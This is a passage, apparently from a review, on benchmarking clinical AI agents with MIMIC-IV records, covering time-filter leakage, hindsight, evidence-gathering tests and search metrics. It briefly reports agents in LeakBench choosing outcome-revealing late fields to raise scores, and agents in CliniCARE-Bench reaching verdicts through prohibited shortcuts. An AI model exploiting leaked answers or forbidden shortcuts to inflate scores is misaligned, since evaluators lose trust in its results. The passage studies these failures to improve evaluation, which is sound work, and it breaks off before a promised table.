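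If the record fits in the prompt, giving the model the full record is a strong option. It avoids the cost of the agent loop, and neither Opus 5 nor Sol clearly gained from searching records that short. For a longer record, a single automatic search is often enough when the question names what to look for, as in a request for a patient's scans. An evidence package can do better than either if someone who knows the answer has selected its contents, as in the pregnancy questions of *ObGynLongBench*, but nobody can prepare such a package while the answer is still unknown.

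Repeated search is most useful when the record is long and the question doesn't reveal which evidence will matter. A question about whether the pneumonia patient's kidneys have got worse points to his creatinine results, and one well-designed search could retrieve them all. In the brain bleed case, the question was which drug the patient would receive next, and nothing in it suggested looking for a CT scan or bleeding.

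## Future information and weak packages as sources of error

An agent with search tools can find entries that were not yet available at the prediction time. If one of them contains the answer, the agent's score rises without any better searching or reasoning. A curated package can lack facts that were available, which lowers the score obtained with the package. Both errors make searching look more useful than it is. They may explain much of the advantage that Wu and colleagues reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, most of which had disappeared by October.

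### Event time and availability time

Event time is when something happened to the patient. Availability time is when a reader of the record could first have seen information about it. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 06:00 and the laboratory stores the potassium result at 07:10. MIMIC-IV records these times as charttime and storetime. If the prediction time is 06:30, a filter that uses charttime gives the model a result that wasn't yet available.

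The gap can be much longer for a discharge summary. In both cases described below, the summary's charttime is midnight at the start of the day, but the record system stored the text that evening or the next morning.

Billing codes for diagnoses have no timestamps in MIMIC-IV. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that trained staff assign the codes after reading the signed notes, and that the codes become final only after the patient leaves. Some hospital data mark certain codes as present on admission, but this does not make the codes available earlier, because staff add the mark after the coding. AgentEHR-Bench gives diagnosis codes the same invented time as EHR-Bench does, one minute before discharge.

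An admissions row is harder to handle because its fields fill up at different times. The row starts with the arrival time and later gains the discharge time, the discharge destination and a flag that shows whether the patient died in the hospital. MIMIC-IV contains only the finished row, so a filter that selects it by admission time reveals the outcome of the stay to a model that should know only how it began. An agent that queries every column of the table gets the death flag even if it wasn't looking for it.

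### Two summaries that contained the answer

Wu and colleagues published one example from each benchmark. In the AgentEHR-Bench example, the agent had to predict a patient's diagnoses at 17:47 on 7 March 2129. The discharge summary named the discharge diagnosis, a flare of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The system didn't store the summary until 18:19, 32 minutes after the prediction time, but the benchmark's filter let it through because its charttime was midnight that morning.

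The patient's doctors very likely knew about the Crohn's flare by 17:47. The leak matters because the task is to work out the diagnoses, about 12 per question on average, from the rest of the record, and a discharge summary states the main ones.

The EHR-Bench example asks whether a patient will die in the hospital. The prediction time was 16:18 on 9 February 2187, 24 hours after admission, and the patient died at 21:56 that evening. The input included a discharge summary that recorded the death, because the filter used the summary's charttime, which was 00:00 on 9 February, almost 22 hours before the patient died. The system stored the summary at 08:19 on 10 February, 16 hours after the prediction time.

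This second leak was in a curated prompt, so a model can receive future information without searching for it. But a package contains only data within its window, while an agent can query every field of every row.

### A stricter filter, table by table

Wu and colleagues responded by filtering the record by availability time and using the same filtered record in both conditions. Each question has a separate view of the patient's database. The table compares the researchers' rules with those they found in the two source benchmarks.

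| Record | Filter in the source benchmark | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions (AgentEHR-Bench) | Whole row visible from admission, with discharge details, death flag and a copy of the discharge summary | Discharge and death fields hidden until discharge, copied summary removed |
| Laboratory results (AgentEHR-Bench) | Visible from collection of the specimen | Visible from storage of the result |
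| Tables without times (AgentEHR-Bench) | Whole table visible | Only rows linked to visible entries, such as an order |
| Discharge summaries (EHR-Bench) | Visible from charttime | Visible once charted and stored |
| Bedside measurements (EHR-Bench) | Neighboring entries merged, whole group visible from its start | Each entry visible from its own availability time |
| Continuous treatments (EHR-Bench) | Visible from the start, sometimes with final duration or total amount | Duration and amount hidden until the treatment ends |
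| Diagnosis codes (both) | Visible from one minute before discharge | Visible from 24 hours after discharge |

The rule for continuous treatments prevents a less obvious leak. Suppose a patient starts a drip at noon to raise dangerously low blood pressure, and the prediction time is 14:00. If the entry already shows a duration of nine hours, it reveals that the patient will still be alive and on the drug at 21:00.

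Procedure codes follow the same 24-hour rule as diagnosis codes. When the task is to predict codes, the filter also hides all codes of that type from the stay in question, whatever the prediction time. An agent can view an X-ray as soon as the hospital has taken it, but can't read the report until the radiologist has finalized it.

The two groups disagree about what AgentEHR-Bench contains. Liao, Xuan and colleagues write that they removed the discharge time, death time, discharge location and death flag from the admissions table. Wu and colleagues report that a selected row still contains the discharge time, discharge location and death flag. The released data may differ from the published description, which anyone with access to MIMIC-IV and the benchmark could check by opening the table.

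A strict filter can also exclude information that doctors already had, because they know things before they write them down. For readmission questions, for example, the prediction time is the moment of discharge. If the doctor finishes the discharge summary an hour later, the model can't read it, although the doctor could have explained most of its contents at the bedside. MIMIC-IV also lacks progress notes, which makes the problem worse. Scores under the stricter filter may therefore understate how well the same model would do with a live chart.

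### Claude Opus 4.6 in May and October

Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful test case because Wu and colleagues reported results for it in both versions of their study.

| Questions | Condition | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, risk forecasts | Self-retrieval | 90.7 | 81.2 |
| | Curated input | about 81.0 | 81.2 |
| | Gain from searching | +9.7 | 0.0 |
| Multimodal, all | Self-retrieval | about 62.6 | 62.4 |
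| | Curated input | 47.5 | 57.2 |
| | Gain from searching | +15.1 | +5.1 |

On risk forecasts, the agent's score fell and the curated score hardly moved. Leaked answers would produce this pattern. The questions ask about death, readmission, length of stay and transfer to intensive care, and a completed admissions row contains the answers to several of them. The death flag shows whether the patient died in the hospital, and the discharge time shows whether the stay exceeded seven days. An agent could retrieve that row in one query, while a 24-hour package would reveal the outcome only if one of its documents leaked it.

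The high May score of 90.7 also suggests leakage. In October, none of the five models scored above 82.2 on these questions in either condition, including Claude Opus 5, the newer model in the same series. Skill is unlikely to explain the older model's higher score, and so is chance, because the margin of error for 720 questions is about two points either way.

If the May version had the same mix of text questions, with 720 of 1,800 about risk, the lost gain on risk forecasts would account for about 3.9 points of the 4.9-point swing in the overall text result.

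On multimodal questions, the agent's score stayed almost the same while the curated score rose by 9.7 points. The likeliest explanation is that the May packages were weak, and that the agent's 15-point advantage came largely from comparing it with a model that had too little to work with. Leakage can't easily explain the rise, because a stricter filter only removes information and so shouldn't raise a score that much. The new prompts must have added something, such as missing evidence or a clearer layout. A more generous scoring rule could also have raised the curated score, but it would probably have raised the agent's too.

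Even the October packages may contain too little evidence for some questions. Searching raised Opus 4.6's score by almost 30 points on the 120 phenotype questions, which account for about 3.6 points of the remaining 5.1-point gain. On the other 869 questions, searching added less than two points.

Neither explanation is proved, because Wu and colleagues changed several things at once. The May agent could search the web and the October agent could not. Losing web access might have lowered the October agent's risk scores, though it is hard to see how a web page would help predict whether a particular patient will die. Wu and colleagues also changed how they turned the evidence packages into prompts. In October, a multimodal prompt included up to 4,000 characters of the linked radiology report.

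The earlier case in which the agent found a radiology report missing from the package is hard to reconcile with that last setting. If the agent was allowed to read the report, the October prompt should have contained it too, unless the length limit cut it off. The case may date from the older packages.

Rerunning the October agent and prompts with the May filter would isolate the effect of leakage. The saved searches contain every result the May agent received, so they could also provide direct evidence. Counting the risk questions for which it received a death flag, a discharge time or a summary from after the prediction time would show how many answers it could have copied.

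Scores on AgentEHR-Bench also fell between the two versions, as one would expect if agents had been reading finished admissions rows and discharge summaries. However, the same changes to the tools make the cause uncertain here too.

Comparisons with the original AgentEHR paper are even harder because Wu and colleagues left out the prescription task, the lowest-scoring of the six for that paper's best system. Without that task, the system's average rises from 28.8 to 30.8. Dropping it therefore accounts for about two points of the apparent ten-point gain to GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.8, while the stricter filter probably hides some real progress.

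### Leakage in other research on MIMIC data

Ramadan and colleagues trained three simple models to predict death in the hospital from the billing codes for that same stay, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. The data covered 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV. On new patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

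The codes most strongly linked to death included those for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A doctor can't use a forecast that depends on a code for brain death, because staff assign the code after the event. Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 used diagnosis codes as input, although the documentation for both versions of the dataset warns against it.

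A high score can therefore be a reason to check the input. EHR-R1, the model that Liao and colleagues trained alongside EHR-Bench, had an AUROC of 0.979 for predicting in-hospital death, compared with 0.903 for Qwen3-235B, which had no such training. EHR-R1's training set of about 3.8 million examples used the same event times as the test. Some of its lead may reflect real knowledge of hospital records, but the model also had ample opportunity to learn which entries reveal the outcome.

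Researchers sometimes find such leaks in their own work. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) replaces the results of an earlier model that predicted death after 48 hours in intensive care. That model's input included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

Software agents that build prediction models can make the same mistake. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents choose the inputs for models that predict death in the hospital. The available fields included some that the hospital fills in later, such as length of stay and procedures. DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose at least one such field in 10 of 10 runs when no prediction time was stated, and in 0 of 10 when the instructions said that the prediction had to be made at admission.

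That instruction worked less well for older models. In August 2026, DeepSeek-chat still used a late field in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided late fields with or without the instruction. Renaming the fields did not change what the agents chose. A filter based on names missed the problem, but a program that traced each input to its source and time caught it.

The agents in *LeakBench* were optimizing a score, and late fields improve that score, so the agents could use them without intending to cheat. A question-answering agent that sees a death flag in an admissions row is in much the same position, so removing the flag is safer than telling the agent to ignore it.

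### What a time filter can't remove

Some notes reveal a future event because staff have already planned it. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) and *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) both warn that notes can describe a discharge before it happens. A note containing "home tomorrow" passes any time filter, and it should, because a doctor could have read it. But a length-of-stay prediction based on that note repeats the staff's decision and is not an independent forecast. Park and colleagues hid the assessment and plan sections in Synthetic Hospital, which removes the most obvious statements of this kind.

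Hindsight can also affect how a doctor describes the past. A discharge summary includes the symptoms the patient reported on arrival, but the doctor writing it already knows the diagnosis and may select the symptoms that fit. Even if a benchmark shows the model only this part of the summary, the choice of details can point to the diagnosis.

Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this effect with 1,053 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. They prepared several versions of each case and asked four language models to choose the main diagnosis from 50 groups. The table shows average accuracy before and after they deleted diagnostic terms from the text.

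| What the model read | Original text | Diagnostic terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Emergency triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary written by a language model from later notes | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

Deleting the terms lowered every score but left the gaps almost unchanged. The texts also contained less obvious clues, such as "melena" (black stools), which suggests bleeding in the gut. Turning the triage version into a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so writing style explained little. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,091 other patients, the gaps were somewhat smaller, at 11.1 and 18.1 points.

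These gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. A doctor who questions a patient on arrival learns much more than a triage record contains, and MIMIC-IV has no notes from that conversation. Some of the extra detail in the discharge history may therefore be information the doctor had from the start. The gaps also depend on the prompt. With different instructions, one model's advantage from the discharge history shrank from 20.7 points to 7.1.

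Zhu and colleagues also tested six agents that could order up to eight examinations and see the patient's real results before giving a diagnosis. On average, these agents scored 7.2 points higher when they started from the summary than from the triage version, and 12.5 points higher when they started from the discharge history. Hindsight therefore raised the agents' scores in this test but hardly changed their ranking.

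## When the model must question a patient or order tests

Unlike an agent searching a finished record, a doctor with a new patient often has to produce the evidence. If a woman arrives with pain in her upper abdomen, there is no lipase result until someone orders that blood test for pancreatitis, and she may not mention her drinking until someone asks. Each test costs money, takes time or causes discomfort, so the doctor also has to judge which results are worth having and when to stop.

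Benchmarks simulate questioning and testing with cases that doctors have already solved. The designers hide the findings, and software releases each one when the model requests it. If the model orders a test that the doctors never did, there is no result to release. Some benchmarks report the result as unavailable, which hints that the doctors saw no need for the test. Others return a made-up but plausible result.

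### Four abdominal diseases

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an early paired experiment of this kind. The team selected 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). These are the MIMIC-IV-CDM cases that Liao and colleagues later reused.

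In the curated condition, the model read the patient's history, physical examination, abdominal imaging reports, and the results of the laboratory tests that guidelines recommend for these four diseases. In the other condition, it started with only the history and had to request everything else. Hager and colleagues left out the radiologists' conclusions, which often named the disease.

| Model | Curated input | Evidence on request | Difference |
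|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | −13.3 |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | −12.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | −11.2 |

The models often skipped tests they needed. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis, and correctly diagnosed 44.1% of them.

The models also made mistakes with evidence they already had. Given a laboratory result and its normal range, WizardLM correctly labeled high values as high only 24.1% of the time. Extra evidence could also lower accuracy. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis improved by 21.6% when it was given only the history and laboratory results instead of all the case information. On 80 of the cases, four hospital doctors with all the information averaged about 89%, and the models scored 16 to 25 points lower.

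Part of the loss may be due to the instructions. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that OASST's prompt listed neither the possible diagnoses nor the available tests. A model will probably order fewer tests if its prompt doesn't list the options.

### Newer models on abdominal pain and other common diagnoses

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the curated condition with newer models, which scored between 82.0% and 90.4%. Even the lowest score, from the small Qwen3.5 2B, is far above those of the 2024 models, which had 70 billion parameters.

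They also built a larger test, with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases, in which an agent must request each item by name, such as an abdominal examination or a troponin test. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9%, Qwen3.6 83.6% and Qwen3.5 2B 51.3%. With curated input on the original four diseases, the same models scored 88.7%, 90.4% and 82.0%. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the larger test uses different patients and covers 15 more diseases. But Gemini's result suggests that a capable model can now gather the evidence for common hospital diagnoses fairly well. However, the test helps the agent by listing the 19 possible diagnoses, and it includes only admissions with enough diagnostic evidence on file.

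On the original cases, an agent that has to request its evidence can outperform models given curated input. In *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called DxEvolve on the 80 cases that the doctors had read. It scored up to 90.4% and did better than the same models with the full package.

However, DxEvolve could also consult medical literature and a memory of lessons from other patients with the same four diseases, while the models with the package could not. On a separate set of 400 cases, DxEvolve was 11.2% more accurate on average than the agent setup from 2024, and 9.1% more accurate than it was without its memory. So most of its advantage depended on the memory, which includes advice on which tests to order. The result shows that experience with similar patients helps, but not that requesting evidence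 is better than receiving it.

### From vignettes to conversations

Other researchers turned written cases into conversations. CRAFT-MD compares a model's diagnosis from a vignette with its diagnosis after questioning a simulated patient with the same history. MediQ gives the model incomplete information and tests whether it identifies what is missing and asks for it. AgentClinic places the model in a simulated clinic with several other agents. These early benchmarks showed that a model's performance can change a great deal when it has to obtain the facts through dialogue.

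*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases from exams, published case reports and hospital data. Each model diagnosed every case twice, once with the complete case and once starting from the main complaint. The simulated patient released stored facts only in response to specific questions, not to requests like "Tell me everything."

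Accuracy fell by an average of 12.75 percentage points when the models had to ask for information. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 65.2% to 49.4%, and Qwen3-32B from 59.4% to 48.3%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one fell the most, from 47.0% to 23.3%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to reason about facts it has been given, but not to decide what to ask. They also found that models often settled on a diagnosis too early.

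The cases in *Hx2Dx*, by Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), are harder. The benchmark has 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes cases partly for their teaching value. The model starts with one sentence that gives the patient's age, sex and reason for the visit. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers briefly in everyday language, or request examinations and tests. If the original doctors did the test, the model gets the real results, including images. Otherwise, it is told that the test is unavailable. After 50 turns it must give a diagnosis. Under curated input, a single prompt gives the model everything it could have obtained through these questions and requests.

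Ravenda and colleagues added a third condition, in which every model made diagnoses from the same conversations. They used those of GLM 5.3 Flash, which had the highest score when it had to ask questions, and removed its diagnoses. The table shows the share of cases that each model got at least partly right.

| Model | Curated input | Own questions | GLM's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
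| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model lost between 24.8 and 36.5 points when it had to ask its own questions. The third condition splits each loss in two:

effect of better questions = score with GLM's questions − score with own questions

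remaining loss = score with curated input − score with GLM's questions

For Llama 4 Scout, better questions recovered 24.4 points (48.0 − 23.6) and 9.9 points (57.9 − 48.0) remained, so most of its loss came from poor questions. For GPT-6 Luna, better questions recovered 8.9 points and 27.6 remained, so most of its loss had other causes.

Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to evidence that even GLM failed to obtain. Missing evidence probably explains much of it, since the curated package includes every test the doctors eventually did, and a late biopsy may practically identify the disease. But the package also presents the facts in one organized prompt, while the conversation spreads them over as many as 50 turns. In Park and colleagues' experiment, working in an agent loop often lowered scores even when the model already had the chart. A condition that delivered the whole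 case over many turns would separate the effect of missing evidence from the effect of layout.

The models may have seen some of these cases in training, since the journal published them between 1992 and 2026. This could also inflate the loss, because a model is more likely to recognize a case from its full details than from one sentence. Ravenda and colleagues propose breaking the results down by publication date, which would help to check this.

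Stopping too early explains little of the loss in this benchmark. Conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were usually slightly longer than successful ones. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, but their scores differed by almost 22 points, so the content of the questions seems to matter more than their number.

### What each diagnosis costs

A model could avoid missing evidence by ordering every test it can name. To discourage this, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) records what each diagnosis would cost. Its benchmark, SDBench, has 304 difficult cases from the same journal. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and releases findings on request.

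The cost has two parts. A series of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs $300, and the visit ends when the model orders a test. Software matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large American health system's 2023 list. Suppose a model asks four questions, orders two tests priced at $50 and $900, and then asks two more questions before making its diagnosis:

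cost = 2 × $300 + $50 + $900 = $1,550

At first, the Gatekeeper reported tests missing from the case as unavailable, but in pilot studies this discouraged reasonable lines of inquiry. Nori and colleagues therefore had it make up results that fit the rest of the case, without labeling them as made up. Doctors reviewed 508 of its real and made-up responses and flagged 8 as potentially problematic. They found none that gave away the diagnosis.

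| Participant | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one model plays a panel of five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the scaffold, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel first asked about hand sanitizer, then confirmed the answer with a targeted test, and spent $795.

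The physicians' score is a poor guide to how doctors would do in practice. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the published answers are easy to find. They spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case, though they had no time limit. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the models' scores cover all 304.

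SDBench has no curated condition, so we can't tell from its scores how much accuracy the models lost by having to gather evidence. Its scores are also hard to compare with those on *Hx2Dx*, although both use cases from the same journal. On SDBench, o3 scored 78.6%, while the best model on *Hx2Dx*, the newer GLM 5.3 Flash, scored 54.4%, even with credit for partly correct answers. The choice of models may explain some of the gap, since Ravenda and colleagues did not test the strongest ones available in late 2026. SDBench also gives more information at the start, lets the model ask several questions at once, and answers in clinical language.

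### Choosing scans and deciding when to stop

Some recent benchmarks fall between searching a record and ordering tests. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CASE, in which the scans already exist but the agent must choose which to inspect. The benchmark has 50,401 multiple-choice questions about 4,739 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British research project. Each had MRI scans at two visits, typically a little over two years apart. The agent selects the visit, organ, type of scan and individual image, and can also request measurements or a draft report from other models.

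Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B, for this task, first on about 140,000 recorded investigations by a larger model and then with rewards for correct answers and sound explanations. They tested it on 4,850 questions about volunteers whose data they hadn't used in training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained 8B model | 76.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.6% |
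| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, the larger model it learned from | 59.7% |
| The 8B model before training | 46.0% |

All the models had the same tools, so access to evidence doesn't explain the gap. Shao and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when they fixed the evidence in advance or removed any one source, such as the follow-up scans. The trained agent therefore uses the evidence it gathers.

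But the trained model's lead over general models doesn't measure search skill alone. The correct answers come from diagnosis records, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some diagnoses may not be visible in the scans. The trained model scored 94.4% on yes-or-no questions about diabetes, which doctors diagnose from blood tests. It may have learned how such diagnoses relate to the volunteers' other details, an advantage that untrained models lack.

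Knowing when to stop is a separate problem. Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, built an agent that can't finish until it meets two conditions. It must have opened enough of the available sections of the record, and its uncertainty must be low enough. The agent assigns a probability p to each possible diagnosis, and the software computes the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Two equally likely diagnoses give H = 1, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47. In one case of intestinal bleeding, the agent tried to finish after opening 35% of the sections, with H at 1.16, above the limit of 1.15. The software made it continue, and it correctly identified a Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine. Without this control, a negative scan misled the same model, and it gave a wrong answer. But the entropy is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a model that gave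 a wrong diagnosis a high probability would pass that part of the check.

Zeng and colleagues compared this agent with a single model that reads the whole case, using 100 cases from each of three datasets. With the four larger models, the agent had higher multiple-choice accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 7.7 points. Without the stopping control, the average gain was 4.0 points. Much of the difference came from one 18-point increase by DeepSeek-V3.2, so the value of the control is uncertain.

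The agent probably did better than the single model because it divided the work into steps, because it had access to medical literature, or both. The comparison doesn't separate these causes. The agent can't have gained by finding more about the patient, because the single model already had the whole case, whereas GPT-5.2's agent, for example, retrieved about 94% to 96% of the key evidence, depending on the dataset.

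### Why some studies find losses and others gains

The early studies found losses of more than ten points, while the two strongest models in Wu and colleagues' study gained about two points by searching a record. Four explanations are plausible, though some have more evidence than others.

Newer models still score lower when they must gather the evidence themselves. *Hx2Dx*, published in November 2026, reports losses two to three times as large as those in Hager and colleagues' experiment. GPT-6 Luna had both the highest score with curated input and the largest loss. But on common diagnoses, newer agents reach more than 80%. Stronger models seem to gather evidence well when the usual tests are enough, but still struggle when the deciding question is hard to think of.

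Better tools and scaffolds help, since MAI-DxO made o3 slightly more accurate at a much lower cost. They may also explain why DxEvolve and *EviDx* beat curated input, but both agents could draw on knowledge from outside the patient's case. Such knowledge can't explain the gains of Wu and colleagues' October agents, which had no web access.

The contents of the package explain more of the difference in results. Hager, Zhan and Ravenda and their colleagues each gave the model essentially all the relevant evidence an agent could obtain, so an agent could match that coverage but not improve on it. Wu and colleagues' 24-hour text packages left room for improvement. Xiang and colleagues' agents searched records rather than questioning patients, and they too did worse than models given the deciding facts.

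Giving a model all the evidence up front explains why an agent that gathers its own doesn't do better, but not why it scores 30 points lower. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well searching the record as they did when Wu and colleagues put all of it in the prompt. The contrast with *Hx2Dx* may come from the rules for releasing evidence. An agent with a database can request every laboratory result from the past week and notice something it wasn't looking for, while a simulated patient who answers only the question asked never volunteers an unexpected detail.

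Simulated patients can explain at most part of the losses, since Hager and colleagues supplied the history in writing and still found losses of 11 to 13 points. Researchers could measure the effect of simulated patients by running the same cases with a talkative patient and a terse one. Ravenda and colleagues deliberately avoided a talkative patient, because one who revealed most of the history in answer to an open question would make the conversation almost the same as curated input.

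## Scoring the search as well as the answer

An agent can miss the deciding evidence and still answer correctly. For example, it may be asked whether the pneumonia patient's kidney function has recently become much worse. The right answer is no, because his creatinine of 1.9 is close to his level over the past year, although old notes list a baseline of 0.9.

| | Answers "no" (right) | Answers "yes" (wrong) |
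|---|---|---|
| Finds the past year's results | Sees that 1.9 is near his usual level | Sees the results but trusts the copied baseline |
| Misses the past year's results | Sees two equal results from today and assumes nothing has changed | Sees only the copied baseline |

Final accuracy is the total of the "right" column, so a correct answer counts the same whether the agent found the evidence or guessed. Suppose one agent finds the evidence for 80 of 100 questions and answers 65 of those correctly, plus 5 of the 20 it has to guess. Another finds the evidence for only 50, answers 45 of those correctly and guesses 25 of the other 50 correctly. Both score 70%, but the first mainly needs to interpret evidence better, while the second needs to search better. In the coverage formula, the second agent has a lower c but a higher a and b.

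*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study at a Japanese university hospital, counts correct answers separately for responses that retrieved all, some or none of the evidence.

Models can often answer correctly without evidence. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) examines a life-science benchmark about clinical development rather than patient records. Predictions made with no supplied evidence were 84.9% accurate on 238 items, and asking for the recorded facts from memory gave 83.6%. A model is unlikely to remember a de-identified patient, but it can still use how common each answer is to guess.

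### Five measures of a search

Evidence recall is the share of the needed entries that the agent retrieves. Precision among the first k results is the share of those results that the question needs:

evidence recall = needed entries retrieved / all needed entries

precision at k = needed entries among the first k results / k

If the kidney question needs five creatinine results and the agent's search returns ten entries, including three of those five, recall is 0.60 and precision at 10 is 0.30. Precision also has a ceiling that depends on k. When a question needs two entries and a search returns 50, precision can't exceed 0.04. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also compares systems that supply roughly equal amounts of text.

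When a question has no matching entries, Lee and colleagues set precision and recall to 1 if the agent also retrieves nothing, so even an agent whose search failed gets full marks. When needed entries exist and the agent retrieves nothing, recall is 0 and the question is excluded from the precision average. An agent that returns nothing on hard questions can therefore keep a high precision, so precision is misleading without recall.

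Low recall is hard to notice. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that checking an answer can generally reveal wrong or irrelevant content, but not important content that is missing. A doctor can check every statement in a summary and never learn that the agent missed a culture report. An agent can also retrieve the report but fail to use it, so Zeng and colleagues score separately whether their agent obtained the key evidence and whether its reasoning used it.

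The other three measures are citation support, process adherence and correct abstention. Citation support is the share of an answer's claims that the cited records back up. Process adherence is how well the agent takes required steps and avoids prohibited ones. Correct abstention means declining to answer when, and only when, the record can't settle the question. Each measure needs a different reference.

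| Measure | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|
| Evidence recall | A complete list of the entries each question requires |
| Precision among the first k results | A relevance label for each of those results |
| Citation support | The cited records, and a judge to compare them with the claims |
| Process adherence | A list of required and prohibited steps, and a log of what the agent did |
| Correct abstention | Cases that experts have labeled as impossible to settle from the record |

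### Four verdicts in CliniCARE-Bench

Scale AI's CliniCARE-Bench scores most of these things together. It has 25 scenarios developed by clinicians, each applied to 30 MIMIC-IV patients, for 750 cases. In each case the agent audits past care, for example by checking whether staff gave the treatments for dangerously high potassium in the safe order. It must answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous".

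In one scenario, the task is to determine whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The baseline is the lowest creatinine from 3 to 12 months before admission, if there is one. A later value counts as injury if it is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times as high.

Suppose the pneumonia patient, whose baseline creatinine was 1.7, had such a scan in intensive care, followed by two creatinine results of 1.9. The verdict is "no". With only one result after the scan, it would be "lack of data", because a higher value might have gone unmeasured. If he were on long-term dialysis, it would be "medically ambiguous", because his creatinine would no longer reflect his own kidney function.

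Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the reference verdicts using the full decision rules. They agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183 and gave three different verdicts on 11, which went to clinicians. In a sample check, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but with only 18 of 24 majority verdicts. If that rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference verdicts, or 6% of the benchmark, are doubtful. This matters because only 5.4 points separate first place from tenth. The clinicians also reviewed the three models' reports instead of the records, so they could easily have overlooked evidence that all three models missed.

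### Right verdicts reached by prohibited shortcuts

Clinicians also wrote a list of required and prohibited steps for each scenario. Prohibited steps include inferring an outcome from a billing code alone and treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Each step is worth one or two points:

process score = (points for required steps taken − points for prohibited steps taken) / all points for required steps

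The lowest possible score is zero. If the required steps are worth 10 points and an agent earns 8 but takes a shortcut with a two-point penalty, it scores 0.60. Defect-free accuracy is stricter, counting a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no prohibited step.

The 16 systems that Scale AI tested had accuracies between 65.3% and 76.1%. Penalizing shortcuts lowered these by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. The table shows seven of the systems, with the drop in percentage points and all other values in percent. "Overcommitted" is how often a system gave a definite verdict when it should have abstained, and "overabstained" is how often it abstained when it should have given a definite verdict.

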